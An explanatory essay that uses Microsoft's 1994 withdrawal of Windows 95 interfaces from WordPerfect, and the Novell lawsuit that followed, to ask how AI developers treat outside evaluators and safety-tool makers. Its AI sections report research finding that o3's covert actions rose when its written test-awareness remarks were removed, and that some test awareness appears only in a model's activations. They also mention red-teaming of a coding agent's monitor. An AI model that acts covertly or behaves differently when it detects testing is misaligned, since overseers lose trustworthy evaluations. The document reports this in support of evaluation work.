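# Does Microsoft's treatment of WordPerfect predict how AI developers will treat outside safety tools and evaluators?

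## What is being compared, and who needs access to an AI model?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decide who may examine those models and how closely. Outsiders who test the models for dangers, or who sell tools to make them safer, depend on that permission. The makers of WordPerfect, a popular word processor, were in a similar position with Microsoft. In October 1994 Microsoft, which sold a competing word processor called Word, withdrew parts of the upcoming Windows 95 that WordPerfect's makers had planned to use. Does that episode predict how AI developers will treat outside safety tools and evaluators?

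### Platforms, interfaces, complements and bundles

A platform is a product that other companies build on or must connect to. For example, studios write games for a games console, and the console's maker decides which games will run.

An interface, or API (application programming interface), is the published set of commands through which outside software uses a platform. A wall socket does the same job for electricity. Anyone who knows its shape and voltage can make a lamp that works without asking the power company. If the power company changed the socket, every lamp maker would have to redesign, and a lamp maker the power company owned would probably learn of the change first.

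A complement is a product that makes another more valuable, as ink does for a printer or a word processor for an operating system. A printer company that also sells ink competes with the other ink makers whose products make its printers more valuable. Bundling means supplying several products together. If a burger restaurant includes chips with every meal, the chip stall next door has to compete with the price of the whole meal, however good its chips are. Microsoft bundled Word into its Office suite.

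A frontier AI model is a platform in this sense. Companies send it text through an API and build products from its output. A program that watches an AI coding agent for dangerous actions is a complement to that agent, and the agent's developer can bundle its own monitor. These terms fit outsiders who sell products better than they fit people who want to look inside the model. WordPerfect's makers wanted an interface that Microsoft had originally intended for outside programmers, while some evaluators ask for access to the model's internals that no customer gets.

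### The outsiders

Independent evaluators test a model, or a developer's safety practices, by agreement with the developer or under a law. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and publishes its findings. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free model time from developers, a kind of subsidy that only the company being examined can supply.

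Other evaluators are less insulated from AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a field funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may start rubber-stamping. Governments also fund evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported more than 100 technical staff when METR had between 21 and 50 employees.

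Some evaluators now work inside AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has started to give a METR team "employee-like access", and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its people to spend four months within OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets terms for such arrangements: frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

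An evaluator that meets those terms does not compete with the developer. A bad finding can still cost the developer money by delaying a release, and a good one can earn it money by reassuring a nervous customer.

Safety tool makers supply filters, monitors or testing software for other people's AI models. Like other software companies, they get their money from customers and investors. They are the group most like WordPerfect, because AI developers make safety tools too. Apollo Research, which first specialized in detecting deception by AI models, is building a monitor for coding agents called Watcher. Its *Reducing the risk* describes a September 2026 pilot with OpenAI in which Apollo attacked Codex auto-review, a checking feature of OpenAI's own coding agent, to find its weaknesses. Watcher and Codex auto-review appear to do overlapping work, though that alone does not show that customers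 choose between them.

Apollo therefore belongs to two groups. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and that it had raised money from investors. It planned to offer its product first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. If a developer that Apollo evaluates became a large paying customer for Watcher, Apollo would struggle to meet the Forum's condition on other business. Apollo has set up a separate product team and reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders. These precautions are sensible, but a developer that disliked Apollo's findings could still put pressure on it by no longer buying its software.

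Uninvited researchers test a model through ordinary public access, without any agreement with the developer. A university, a grant or their own savings pays for the work, and they seldom sell anything that competes with the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) gives the example of an artist whose testing showed that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The developer sees these researchers as customers and can close their accounts. This risk may deter many of them from testing at all, according to the same paper. Company documents often welcome independent research without making clear which tests the usage policy allows. Enforcement at OpenAI was often lax, the paper adds, so at least some of the deterrent came from uncertainty rather than actual bans. People who tested Meta's Llama models could avoid the problem by downloading the model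 and running it on their own machines.

Some researchers have good reason to test a model without the developer's invitation. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would spoil some tests. For example, to learn whether a developer's abuse detection catches a misbehaving account, the tester needs an account that looks like everyone else's.

### What each kind of access can reveal

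*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, meaning access to a model's outputs, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system under test. It also notes that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. The access that improves an evaluator's work is therefore also what a rival would most want. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) accepts black-box testing as a start but argues that rigorous audits need much more access.

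Black-box access before release lets an evaluator test whether a model can help with something dangerous while there is still time to act on the result. An evaluator who must wait for the release will find any danger only after the public has access to it. The released product's guardrails can also hide what the model can do, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

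Grey-box access adds some internal information, for instance the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or fragment of a word) as it wrote. This helps with a question that outputs alone answer badly: how likely is a rare harmful reply? Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply once in a million attempts. A black-box tester would have to ask about three million times for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A tester who can score a chosen reply needs only one pass, because the log-probability of the whole reply is the sum over its tokens:

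log P(reply | prompt) = Σ log P(token *t* | prompt, earlier tokens)

The figure applies only to that exact wording, so a harmful reply worded differently would need its own calculation. Even so, the calculation takes far less work than sending three million queries. Charnock and colleagues also include fine-tuning at this level of access. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the evaluator's own data, which can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary questions miss.

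White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's full internal workings, including its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Evaluators can use these to investigate whether a model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so in writing. Many models write out their intermediate reasoning in a chain of thought, and sometimes remark there that the situation looks like a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model in which the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed these remarks, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted similar ones. Even that experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which standard black-box access does not allow.

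Reading the chain of thought is not enough, however, if a model recognizes a test without writing that down. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found unwritten test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for written awareness. These figures suggest that an outsider limited to the written reasoning would have missed most of the test awareness. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants deeper access for its own work, but the figures come from Anthropic's own analysis.

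Evaluators cannot answer some questions even with full access to a model's network. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to material such as documents, code and training data. Internal documents and logs can show whether a company's monitors cover every copy of a model that its staff run. Tests of a finished model cannot detect gaps in that coverage, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Training data can show how much dual-use material, useful for medicine and weapons alike, the developer's filters missed. A version of the model without safety training, often called "helpful-only", shows whether a model that declines a dangerous request lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse.

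Researchers classify some types of access differently. Charnock and colleagues list raw chain of thought and helpful-only models under black-box access. Brundage and colleagues list chain of thought under grey-box access, and helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. A developer's statement that it gave an evaluator "grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the evaluator received.

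### Three proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues try to clarify this by combining model access with two other things an evaluator needs, information and time. They start from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means. Each level below includes everything in the level above it.

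| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries before release, versions from during training, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal test results, design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
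| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities, responses of safety filters | Detailed internal test methods, tool configurations, sampling settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full activations and gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to safety filters | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that hinge on the result |

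The paper matches the levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is the paper's interpretation, and a regulator might read the code differently. The labels are also less precise than the lists beneath them. AL1 is labelled "minimal information" but includes the design and performance of safety filters, which the paper elsewhere grades as "substantial". When the paper appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, so AL3 was still an aspiration.

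More of one resource, such as information, does not reliably make up for less of another, such as model access or time. Black-box testing may miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) even if the evaluator has read the entire training set. Similarly, a large set of internal reports is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read it.

### When one case predicts another

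A single case from 1994 is weak evidence about AI developers unless they share Microsoft's motive and its ability to act on it, and face similar constraints.

Microsoft sold Word, so it stood to gain if WordPerfect ran badly on Windows. An AI developer could have the same motive towards a company whose monitor competes with its own. That motive is much harder to see with METR, an evaluator that has no product to displace. A developer might still want to keep METR out to avoid bad publicity or protect trade secrets, but those motives would lead to different behaviour. A developer that feared competition would obstruct tool makers and welcome evaluators. One that feared bad publicity would be most likely to turn away people who publish freely, whether or not they sell anything. One that feared losing trade secrets would limit the deepest access and be wary of everyone who asked for it. Whom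 a developer turns away, and what level of access it refuses them, is therefore evidence of its motive.

A developer's power over an outsider depends on what the outsider can do after a refusal. Microsoft was the only supplier of Windows. AI developers control their APIs, their terms of service and their customers' accounts, but several of them sell comparable models. A tool maker that loses one developer's cooperation can look for customers among users of another developer's model. An evaluator can't switch models in this way, because testing Google's model provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's is safe. In this respect a developer has more power over an evaluator than over a tool maker, although only the tool maker might compete with it.

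The constraints are whatever makes it harder for a company to refuse access: law, customers, regulators, and its own promises. In 1994, few members of the public cared which Windows commands a word processor could use. Anthropic, by contrast, has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and signatories of the EU code accept outside evaluation as part of it. Such constraints might lead a developer with Microsoft's motive and power to behave differently. But they protect some outsiders far better than others, and a pledge to work with chosen evaluators doesn't protect an uninvited researcher whose account the developer decides to close.

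## What did Microsoft do to WordPerfect?

Most of the evidence about the episode comes from a lawsuit. Novell, a network software company, bought WordPerfect in June 1994, sold it in March 1996 and sued Microsoft in November 2004. An eight-week trial in late 2011 ended without a verdict, though eleven of the twelve jurors would apparently have found Microsoft liable. The judge, J. Frederick Motz, then ruled for Microsoft. His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Novell, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (2012), is the best single account because he accepted some of the most damaging evidence against Microsoft even while ruling for it. The two companies' briefs are more detailed, but their lawyers wrote them to win the case. Witnesses were recalling events from seventeen years earlier, so the emails and planning documents of the time generally deserve more weight than the testimony.

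### WordPerfect before Windows 95

WordPerfect Corporation made the leading word processor for DOS, an older operating system in which users typed commands. In a brief asking Motz to rule in its favour, Microsoft (2012) cites testimony that WordPerfect once had about 75% of the word processing market and that the DOS version brought in 80% to 90% of the company's revenue.

Microsoft was meanwhile developing Windows, which people operated by clicking on pictures with a mouse. In the autumn of 1989 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, stopped Pete Peterson of WordPerfect at a conference and told him to write for Windows. Peterson was reluctant. According to a colleague, he didn't want to put "another penny in Bill Gates' pocket". He also had a commercial reason, since he wanted anyone but his main competitor to own the operating system. Microsoft's advice was also inconsistent, since some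 of its executives were encouraging developers to write for a different system, OS/2. Microsoft released Windows 3.0 in May 1990, and it sold extremely well. WordPerfect's first version for it came out eighteen months later, in November 1991.

Novell's chief executive, Robert Frankenberg, was more eager to work with Microsoft. On June 24, 1994, Novell completed its purchase of WordPerfect and Borland's spreadsheet, Quattro Pro, for about $1.55 billion in total. It planned to sell them together in a suite called PerfectOffice. On June 10, two weeks before the deal closed, Microsoft had given WordPerfect and other software companies a beta, or test version, of Windows 95. Novell's managers were enthusiastic about it.

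### What the namespace extensions did

The beta contained the interfaces that Novell later sued over. Gorsuch (2013), in *Novell v. Microsoft Corporation*, the appeal ruling, explains them through a routine task, opening a saved document:

1. The user clicks "Open" in the word processor's File menu, and a window appears with a list of files to choose from.
2. To fill that window, the word processor has to find out what is in the computer's folders. Its makers can write their own code for this or call on code that is already in Windows.
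3. Windows 95 arranged the places where a user might look in a tree on the left of the window. They included the Desktop and the Recycle Bin, and each such place was a "namespace". Clicking on one displayed its contents on the right.
4. The namespace extensions let an outside company's program show these places in its own file-open window and add new ones.

Novell wanted to add several places of its own, including its email program and a library of clip art. Someone writing a newsletter in WordPerfect could then have clicked the clip-art library and opened a picture as if it were in an ordinary folder. Novell hoped people would "live in" WordPerfect and seldom need to leave it.

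The word processor could run without the extensions. In December 1993 Microsoft told developers that they were "Not for most applications!" and suited programs such as email and document management. Adam Harral, a Novell programmer, testified that he knew of nothing the word processor itself needed them for. But he and his colleagues wrote the code shared by all of Novell's office programs, including the file-open window, and they thought customers would expect that window to show the same places as Windows did. Satoshi Nakajima, the Microsoft engineer who invented the extensions, agreed that Novell's planned additions were the kind of thing he had designed the extensions for.

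### What Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft began promoting the extensions to WordPerfect at a meeting in November 1993. In June 1994 it supplied partial instructions for using them, with the rest to follow. By October, Novell's programmers had finished 80% of the code that depended on the extensions and expected to complete the rest by December, according to the company's *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2012).

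On October 3, 1994, Gates emailed his executives: "I have decided that we should not publish these extensions." He wrote that Microsoft should wait until it could offer deeper integration that would be "harder for the likes of Notes, WordPerfect to achieve" and would "give Office a real advantage". Lotus, another competitor, made Notes. Microsoft then removed the instructions from the next beta and told developers not to rely on the interfaces.

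Existing versions of WordPerfect ran on Windows 95, as Novell's technical expert acknowledged at trial. People sometimes say that Microsoft stopped WordPerfect from working on Windows, and Novell came close to saying so in its 2004 complaint, which alleged that in many cases a user "literally could not open a document he previously created and saved". Microsoft had already shared the interfaces when it withdrew support for them, and the withdrawal applied to all outside developers.

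The licence allowed this. It let Microsoft make substantial changes to the beta before Windows 95 went on sale, and it put "the entire risk" of using the beta on WordPerfect. Frankenberg and other Novell witnesses accepted that betas change, and Novell's own licence for its test software had similar terms.

Although Microsoft had the right to change the beta, Novell argued in a brief during the trial that the change hurt it more than an outright refusal of access in November 1993 would have. Novell said its programmers needed about a year to write a replacement and could have finished well before Windows 95 went on sale, but instead spent most of that year building on interfaces that Microsoft then withdrew. The argument is good in principle for anyone who builds on access that the owner can take back. It is less convincing for Novell, which spent most of 1994 improving its products for the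 previous version of Windows. A planning document from August 1994 recorded "very few resources" for Windows 95, so Novell might not have used the extra time.

### Why Novell wrote its own code

After the withdrawal, Novell could have kept using the interfaces, which were still in the beta. But the instructions were incomplete, Microsoft would no longer help, and it warned developers that the interfaces might stop working in a later release.

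It could also have used the standard file-open window that Microsoft supplied free with Windows 95. Gary Gibb, who managed PerfectOffice for Windows 95, testified that this would have been "quite easy". But customers would have lost features they already had. Many of them used WordPerfect's own file-open window to rename, preview and search for documents.

In January 1995 Novell chose to write its own window and reproduce what the interfaces had done. Harral and a colleague, Greg Richardson, sometimes worked more than 80 hours a week. According to a July memo, there was "no conceivable way" to finish by August 22, two days before the launch of Windows 95.

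Novell had good reason to care about this window. In a 1994 analysis, Microsoft noted that WordPerfect's version was "winning rave reviews from the press" and listed functions it had that the standard Windows one lacked. Microsoft Office didn't use the standard window either. Roger Noll, an economist who testified for Novell, described the choice between an inferior product and a late one as "two different ways to commit suicide".

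Some of Novell's staff disagreed. Karl Ford, who led work on WordPerfect's user interface, told Gibb that the standard window was the safest route if the schedule mattered. He heard colleagues suggest using it for the first release and adding Novell's own in the next. Dave LeFevre, the suite's marketing director, who later worked for Microsoft, also wanted the standard window. In hindsight the two-stage plan looks better than what Novell did, because Novell could have restored missing features in an update but had only one chance to release WordPerfect around the launch of Windows 95.

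### Why Gates withdrew the interfaces

Gates's email is the best evidence that he wanted to hold competitors back, and Novell connected it to an earlier plan. In June 1993, Microsoft executives met at his estate on Hood Canal, Washington. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, they discussed a plan to reserve the functions of the namespace extensions for Microsoft's own applications. The plan was meant to give those applications "a very significant lead" and make competitors' products "look 'old'". The planners feared that without it, Word and Excel would have to compete "on even turf" and would "almost certainly lose ground".

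Microsoft never carried out the Hood Canal plan, as Novell's lawyer conceded at trial. By November 1993 it was telling WordPerfect that it would share the interfaces after all. Motz still thought it reasonable to use the plan as evidence of what Gates was thinking in October 1994. By then Gates had a new reason to worry, because on September 20 he had watched Novell demonstrate new technology at a conference. He wrote afterwards that Novell was "a lot more aware of how the world is changing" than he had thought.

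Microsoft said the reasons were technical. To save memory, Nakajima had designed the extensions to run in the same process as the Windows shell, the part of Windows that users see and click on. A bug in another company's extension could therefore crash the whole system. He compared this to a navigation device built into a car's computer, which is neater than one on the dashboard but may disable the car if it fails. Novell's technical expert agreed that a badly written program could cause such a crash, and that Microsoft could not control the quality of outside developers' work.

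The design had opponents inside Microsoft too. Other teams were working on Windows NT, which was meant for businesses, and on a future version called Cairo. Neither team wanted to support the extensions in its own product. NT's customers included stock exchanges, for which a crash would be especially serious. The Cairo team sent Nakajima 100 pages to show that its approach was better. He read them, decided that the objections were right and didn't defend his design when Gates met with executives about it. The day after Gates announced his decision, Bob Muglia of the NT team called it "very good news" because the interfaces introduced "significant robustness issues".

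Microsoft's brief gave the further reason that the extensions did less than Gates had hoped. Gates testified that the deeper integration described in his email was what the Cairo team was trying to build, and that by "WordPerfect" he had meant GroupWise, Novell's email program. He could have meant GroupWise, since Notes was also used for email, but he would still have wanted to beat a Novell product.

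Microsoft's dealings with outside developers make its explanation harder to accept. Novell quoted a script that Microsoft prepared for staff who had to give developers the news. The script gave compatibility, reliability and the release schedule as reasons and said that all Microsoft applications using the interfaces had been required to stop. That was false, because Marvel, the program that connected users to Microsoft's online service, MSN, kept using them. Marvel couldn't otherwise have been ready in time. An instruction in capital letters told staff not to mention Marvel.

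Microsoft answered that Marvel was part of Windows 95, not a separate product. Microsoft could also test Marvel itself, so it could keep the interfaces for that program and still have a real fear of bugs in other companies' software. But that fear did not require Microsoft to tell developers that all its applications had stopped using the interfaces. According to Novell, Microsoft later published the interfaces again.

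The crash risk and the internal dispute were both real, and either might have been enough to end support for the extensions. But when Gates explained the decision to his executives, he wrote about competitors and did not mention crashes. Motz concluded that a jury could reasonably find the technical reasons to be a pretext. Most likely, Gates already wanted to end support for competitive reasons, and the engineers' objections made it easier to do so.

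Office did not use the withdrawn functions. Microsoft's expert found no trace of them in Office 95, Office 97 or Office 2000, and Novell's expert agreed about the years he had examined, 1994 to 1996. The withdrawal therefore gave Office no feature that WordPerfect lacked, and any advantage came from delaying its competitors. Gorsuch describes the decision in those terms. Withdrawing the functions would make Windows 95 slightly less attractive, because fewer outside programs would be ready for it, but Microsoft's own programs would be available first, and the company expected to gain overall.

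### Did the withdrawal delay PerfectOffice?

Windows 95 launched on August 24, 1995, and Novell wanted PerfectOffice in shops within 90 days. The suite came out in May 1996, nine months after the launch, and by then Novell had sold it to the software company Corel. Novell blamed the delay on the lost interfaces, while Microsoft blamed it on the Quattro Pro spreadsheet. PerfectOffice needed both the spreadsheet and the new file-open window, so the release date depended on whichever was finished last.

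The documents about Quattro Pro count against Novell. In February 1995 its programmers were still working on foreign-language versions of the previous release and expected to continue until the end of March. On March 1 a Novell vice-president postponed the suite's release to manufacturing until December 30, because the Quattro Pro team thought that date more realistic, and put WordPerfect on the same schedule. December 30 turned out to be 128 days after the launch of Windows 95, which was outside Novell's own release window. Project documents from March and May listed a late Quattro Pro as the greatest overall risk.

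Things got worse just before Christmas 1995, when about fifteen more people resigned from the Quattro Pro team in California, leaving two. Nolan Larsen, a Novell manager who visited in January, found "kind of a train wreck" and testified that the team couldn't locate the source code. These departures are part of Microsoft's case, but they came a month after the 90 days had run out, so they cannot explain why Novell missed that deadline.

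Novell replied with a schedule that listed Quattro Pro as "code complete" on August 23, 1995, the day before the launch. Gibb testified that the spreadsheet had not delayed anything and that the work still going on in December was "cleaning and polishing". Novell added that outside testing of Quattro Pro had been waiting for the shared code that Harral and Richardson were writing.

But a code-complete program still needs testing and repair. The previous version of PerfectOffice reached that stage in July 1994 and went on sale five months later, in December. Five months from August 23, 1995 would have put the new release in late January 1996. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Novell would have missed its deadline by about two months even if Microsoft had never withdrawn the interfaces. The actual delay was about six months. The withdrawal may explain some of the difference, and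 the resignations surely explain some of it. Motz went further and held that no reasonable jury could blame Microsoft for the missed deadline.

### Novell's silence

Brad Silverberg, the executive in charge of Windows 95, predicted that the withdrawal would set off a "firestorm" of protest from outside developers, including WordPerfect. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah found no evidence that Novell ever complained to Microsoft about it. On October 12, 1994, nine days after Gates's decision, Brad Struss, who worked with outside developers for Microsoft, reported that WordPerfect and four other companies "appear to be OK with this". Novell left the work to a middle manager and two programmers, and it produced no memo that put the choice between the three options to its senior executives.

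Microsoft emphasized the occasions when Novell could have objected. Two Novell executives had dinner with Gates in November 1994. Frankenberg met Gates in January 1995, partly to complain about other matters, and the namespace extensions do not appear in Novell's eight pages of minutes from that meeting.

Novell disputed that it had stayed silent. It cited Harral's calls to a Microsoft support line and Frankenberg's complaints to Gates in 1995 about undocumented interfaces in general. But Harral could not date the calls or name anyone he had spoken to, and Frankenberg did not recall mentioning these particular interfaces. Novell argued more convincingly that it had believed Microsoft's technical explanation and had reason to avoid a dispute, because its networking software depended on Microsoft's cooperation.

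That is plausible. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for free use of its models, as METR does, has a similar reason to keep its complaints quiet, so a lack of public complaints is poor evidence that access is adequate. It is harder to explain why Novell's executives wrote so little about the problem in their own papers. A board review eventually blamed "MS interference" for the delay to Novell's Windows 95 products. But if the withdrawal had looked fatal in October 1994, someone senior would probably have written about it then.

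### Office and WordPerfect's decline

Microsoft had sold Word and Excel together in Office since 1990, four years before Gates's email, but the 2011 trial was not about that bundling. Novell had also sued over the markets for word processors and spreadsheets, but it filed those claims too late. Only a claim about the market for operating systems survived.

Office did a great deal of damage to WordPerfect independently of the namespace extensions. By Novell's estimates, software companies sold about 800,000 suites in 1992 and more than 3 million in 1994. In April 1994, 72% of the word processors sold for Windows in North America came as part of a suite. Someone who bought Office for Excel also got Word and had less reason to pay for WordPerfect. WordPerfect had no spreadsheet of its own, and its first suite, released in May 1993, included Borland's Quattro Pro. One sales director described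 that suite as separate applications "put together in a cardboard box". Frankenberg testified that the "major reason" for WordPerfect's decline in 1994 was that it had no suite to offer.

The quality of WordPerfect's Windows versions also mattered. Reviews of the first, in 1991, were lukewarm. The company's own planners acknowledged that the press and many users thought version 6.0, released in October 1993, was too slow and had too many bugs. In July 1994 an internal Novell document rated Word and Excel "the strongest combination in the industry". WordPerfect then improved quickly. Reviewers liked version 6.1 when it came out in November 1994, and Gates described a WordPerfect release from that year as "very scary".

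WordPerfect's market share varies widely depending on which market one measures. In the table below, the 36% figure comes from Novell, and the others come from Microsoft, which drew on market research and Novell's own documents.

| Product and market | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WordPerfect, sales of word processors for Windows | 1992 | 31% |
| WordPerfect, sales of word processors for Windows | 1994 | 24% |
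| WordPerfect, sales of word processors for Windows | 1995 | 16% |
| WordPerfect, all copies in use on DOS and Windows | 1994 | 36% (Word: 37%) |
| PerfectOffice, sales of suites | January to July 1995 | about 8% |
| Microsoft Office, sales of suites | April 1995 estimate | 86% |

Novell preferred to cite the 36% figure, which put WordPerfect level with Word. But that figure included many people still using the DOS version, and DOS was in decline. In April 1995, a Novell document reported that only 30% of WordPerfect's DOS users were staying with it when they moved to Windows.

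The withdrawal can explain little of this decline. It affected only programs written for Windows 95, which nobody could buy until late August 1995. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah put WordPerfect's share of the Windows market just before that launch at roughly 15%, about half its 1992 share. Novell had also damaged the business. About 93% of the people it laid off in August 1994 were former WordPerfect employees, including many of the salespeople who knew the large customers. LeFevre testified that sales fell sharply afterwards.

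The effect of bundling is harder to separate from that of quality, because Office was both the first suite and a good one. PerfectOffice 3.0, released for the older version of Windows in December 1994, provides a partial test. Novell finally had a proper suite with favourable reviews, and the withdrawn interfaces did not affect it, but it took only about 8% of the market. Bundling and good reviews were evidently not enough for a company that arrived more than four years after Office with a reputation for slow, buggy software. Motz suggested that sales were also poor because many customers were waiting for Windows 95 before they bought anything.

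That possibility is the best reason to give the withdrawal more weight. In January 1994 about 74% of users had not yet chosen a suite, and Windows 95 would have prompted many of them to do so. By missing its launch, Novell may have lost its last good chance to recover. Yet Noll, Novell's own economist, expected that a PerfectOffice released on time for Windows 95 would have had about the same share as the previous version. If he was right, Novell would still have been a distant third, behind Office and Lotus's SmartSuite, which had about 13%.

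## Why did Microsoft win in court?

Microsoft won mainly because US competition law rarely requires a company, even a monopolist, to keep helping a rival. Novell also sued too late to bring its most natural claim.

### The claim that came too late

Novell's most obvious claim was that Microsoft had used Windows to take over the market for word processors, but Novell sued too late to bring it. US law gives a company four years to bring a federal antitrust (competition law) claim. Novell's claims dated from before March 1996, when it sold WordPerfect, and it did not sue until November 2004.

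Part of Novell's case survived because an antitrust suit by the federal government pauses the time limit for private claims about the same matters, and the US government had sued Microsoft in May 1998. The government's complaint concerned the markets for operating systems and web browsers. Duncan (2007) explained in *Novell, Incorporated v. Microsoft Corporation* that an appeals court therefore let Novell sue over operating systems but not over word processors or spreadsheets. A group of states had included office software in their own suit and then dropped it, but that suit could not have helped Novell, because only suits by the federal government pause the time limit.

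Microsoft also tried to have the remaining claim dismissed, arguing that Novell could not sue over the operating-system market because it was neither a customer nor a competitor there. Duncan disagreed, partly because no better-placed company had come forward. Computer makers, for instance, might have depended too heavily on Microsoft to sue it.

### How a worse Windows could protect Windows

Novell had lost sales of office software, but it had to prove that Microsoft withdrew the interfaces in a way that helped it keep its monopoly in operating systems. The withdrawal seemed to do the opposite by making Windows less attractive.

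Novell's answer relied on a chicken-and-egg problem that protected Windows. People want an operating system with many programs, and developers want to write for one with many users, but a new operating system has neither. Novell had two theories about how its software might have helped a competitor get past this barrier.

One argument was the "franchise theory". Earlier versions of WordPerfect had run on many operating systems. If PerfectOffice had become popular and run on a competitor such as Linux, its users could have left Windows and kept their office programs. The delay pushed those people towards Microsoft Office, which on ordinary PCs ran only on Windows.

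The other theory concerned middleware, software that runs on an operating system and offers its own interfaces to other programs. PerfectOffice contained some middleware, so an outside company could have written an address book for PerfectOffice instead of for Windows, and it would have worked wherever PerfectOffice did. With enough programs like that, people would have cared less about which operating system they had.

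Some Microsoft executives took the threat from middleware seriously. John Ludwig wrote in an internal email that "our worst nightmare" was Novell or Lotus making its middleware a standard. In a 1997 email, Jeff Raikes told the investor Warren Buffett that owning the key applications would "dramatically widen the 'moat'" around Windows. Raikes wrote almost three years after the withdrawal, so his email is weaker evidence of what Gates had in mind. Both emails suggest that Microsoft feared middleware in general, but they don't show that PerfectOffice, with its small market share, could have become a serious threat.

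### The hung jury and Motz's ruling

Gates testified for two days, according to CTV News' *Judge tosses out antitrust case against Microsoft*. The jury then deliberated for three days, with as much as $1.3 billion at stake. The one juror who held out against Novell, a 21-year-old security guard, said in KSL's *Lone holdout deadlocks jury in 2-month Novell-Microsoft trial* that the case required "so many inferences" that he thought a verdict against Microsoft would be unfair.

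Microsoft then asked Motz to decide the case himself, which a judge can do when no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence. Eleven of the twelve jurors had just sided with Novell, but Motz said that if a majority of jurors could prevent such a ruling, no judge could ever set aside a verdict for lack of evidence. He accepted much of what the eleven may have believed about Gates's motives, but he didn't think those motives made the withdrawal illegal.

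Motz gave three reasons, each enough on its own. The most important was that withdrawing the interfaces was not anticompetitive in the legal sense. Novell's lawyer had conceded that Microsoft could lawfully have kept them secret from the start. Novell argued that sharing them and then taking them back was different, because Microsoft had intentionally harmed competition. Motz answered that keeping them secret would have been just as intentional.

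The judge accepted that a withdrawal might be illegal if it involved deception or ended a profitable relationship, but he found neither. Shortly before Gates's decision, a Microsoft employee had reported that Novell was not yet using the interfaces. That report was wrong if, as Novell said, its programmers had written most of the code by then. But even a mistaken report is evidence that Microsoft did not set out to trap Novell. Microsoft also kept helping Novell with other parts of Windows 95.

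Motz's second reason was that the evidence didn't support either of Novell's theories. Microsoft had kept about 90% of the operating system market even when WordPerfect led its own market and ran on several operating systems. To work as middleware, Novell's software would have had to be on a very large share of Windows computers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah put PerfectOffice's share of Windows suites below 5%. The share was 8% in Microsoft's figures, but that is also far too small. The namespace extensions also existed only in Windows, so code that relied on them would have been hard to move to another operating system.

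Finally, Motz thought Novell's lawyers had put the claim together long after the event, because Novell had shown so little urgency at the time. This is the least convincing of his reasons, given Novell's motive for keeping quiet.

Motz rejected Microsoft's argument that its technical reasons were enough to decide the case. A jury could have found that those reasons were pretexts, so he would have ruled against Microsoft if they had been the only issue. He admitted that the result might seem "somewhat disturbing" because it arguably rewarded Microsoft for "unsavory behavior" in the applications market. But he blamed Novell for waiting until it was too late to sue over that market.

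### The freedom not to deal

Novell appealed to the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Utah, and lost again in September 2013. Gorsuch, who wrote the ruling and later joined the Supreme Court, relied only on Motz's first reason and did not decide whether the other two were right.

Gorsuch started from the general rule that companies may choose whom they deal with, and gave several arguments for it. If courts forced monopolists to share what they build, both monopolists and their rivals would have less reason to build. Sharing also requires competitors to agree on terms, which could help them collude. If they couldn't agree, judges would have to set the price and conditions. Gorsuch said this would make judges "central planners", and that they have not always done that job well.

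If a court ordered an AI developer to open its model to a rival maker of safety monitors, it would have to decide which internal data the rival could see, how soon, at what price and with what protection for trade secrets. It might have to decide all this again for the next model.

The Supreme Court had made an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the joint pass and refused to sell the smaller company its tickets, even at full retail price. A business that turns down full-price sales appears to be giving up money to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company.

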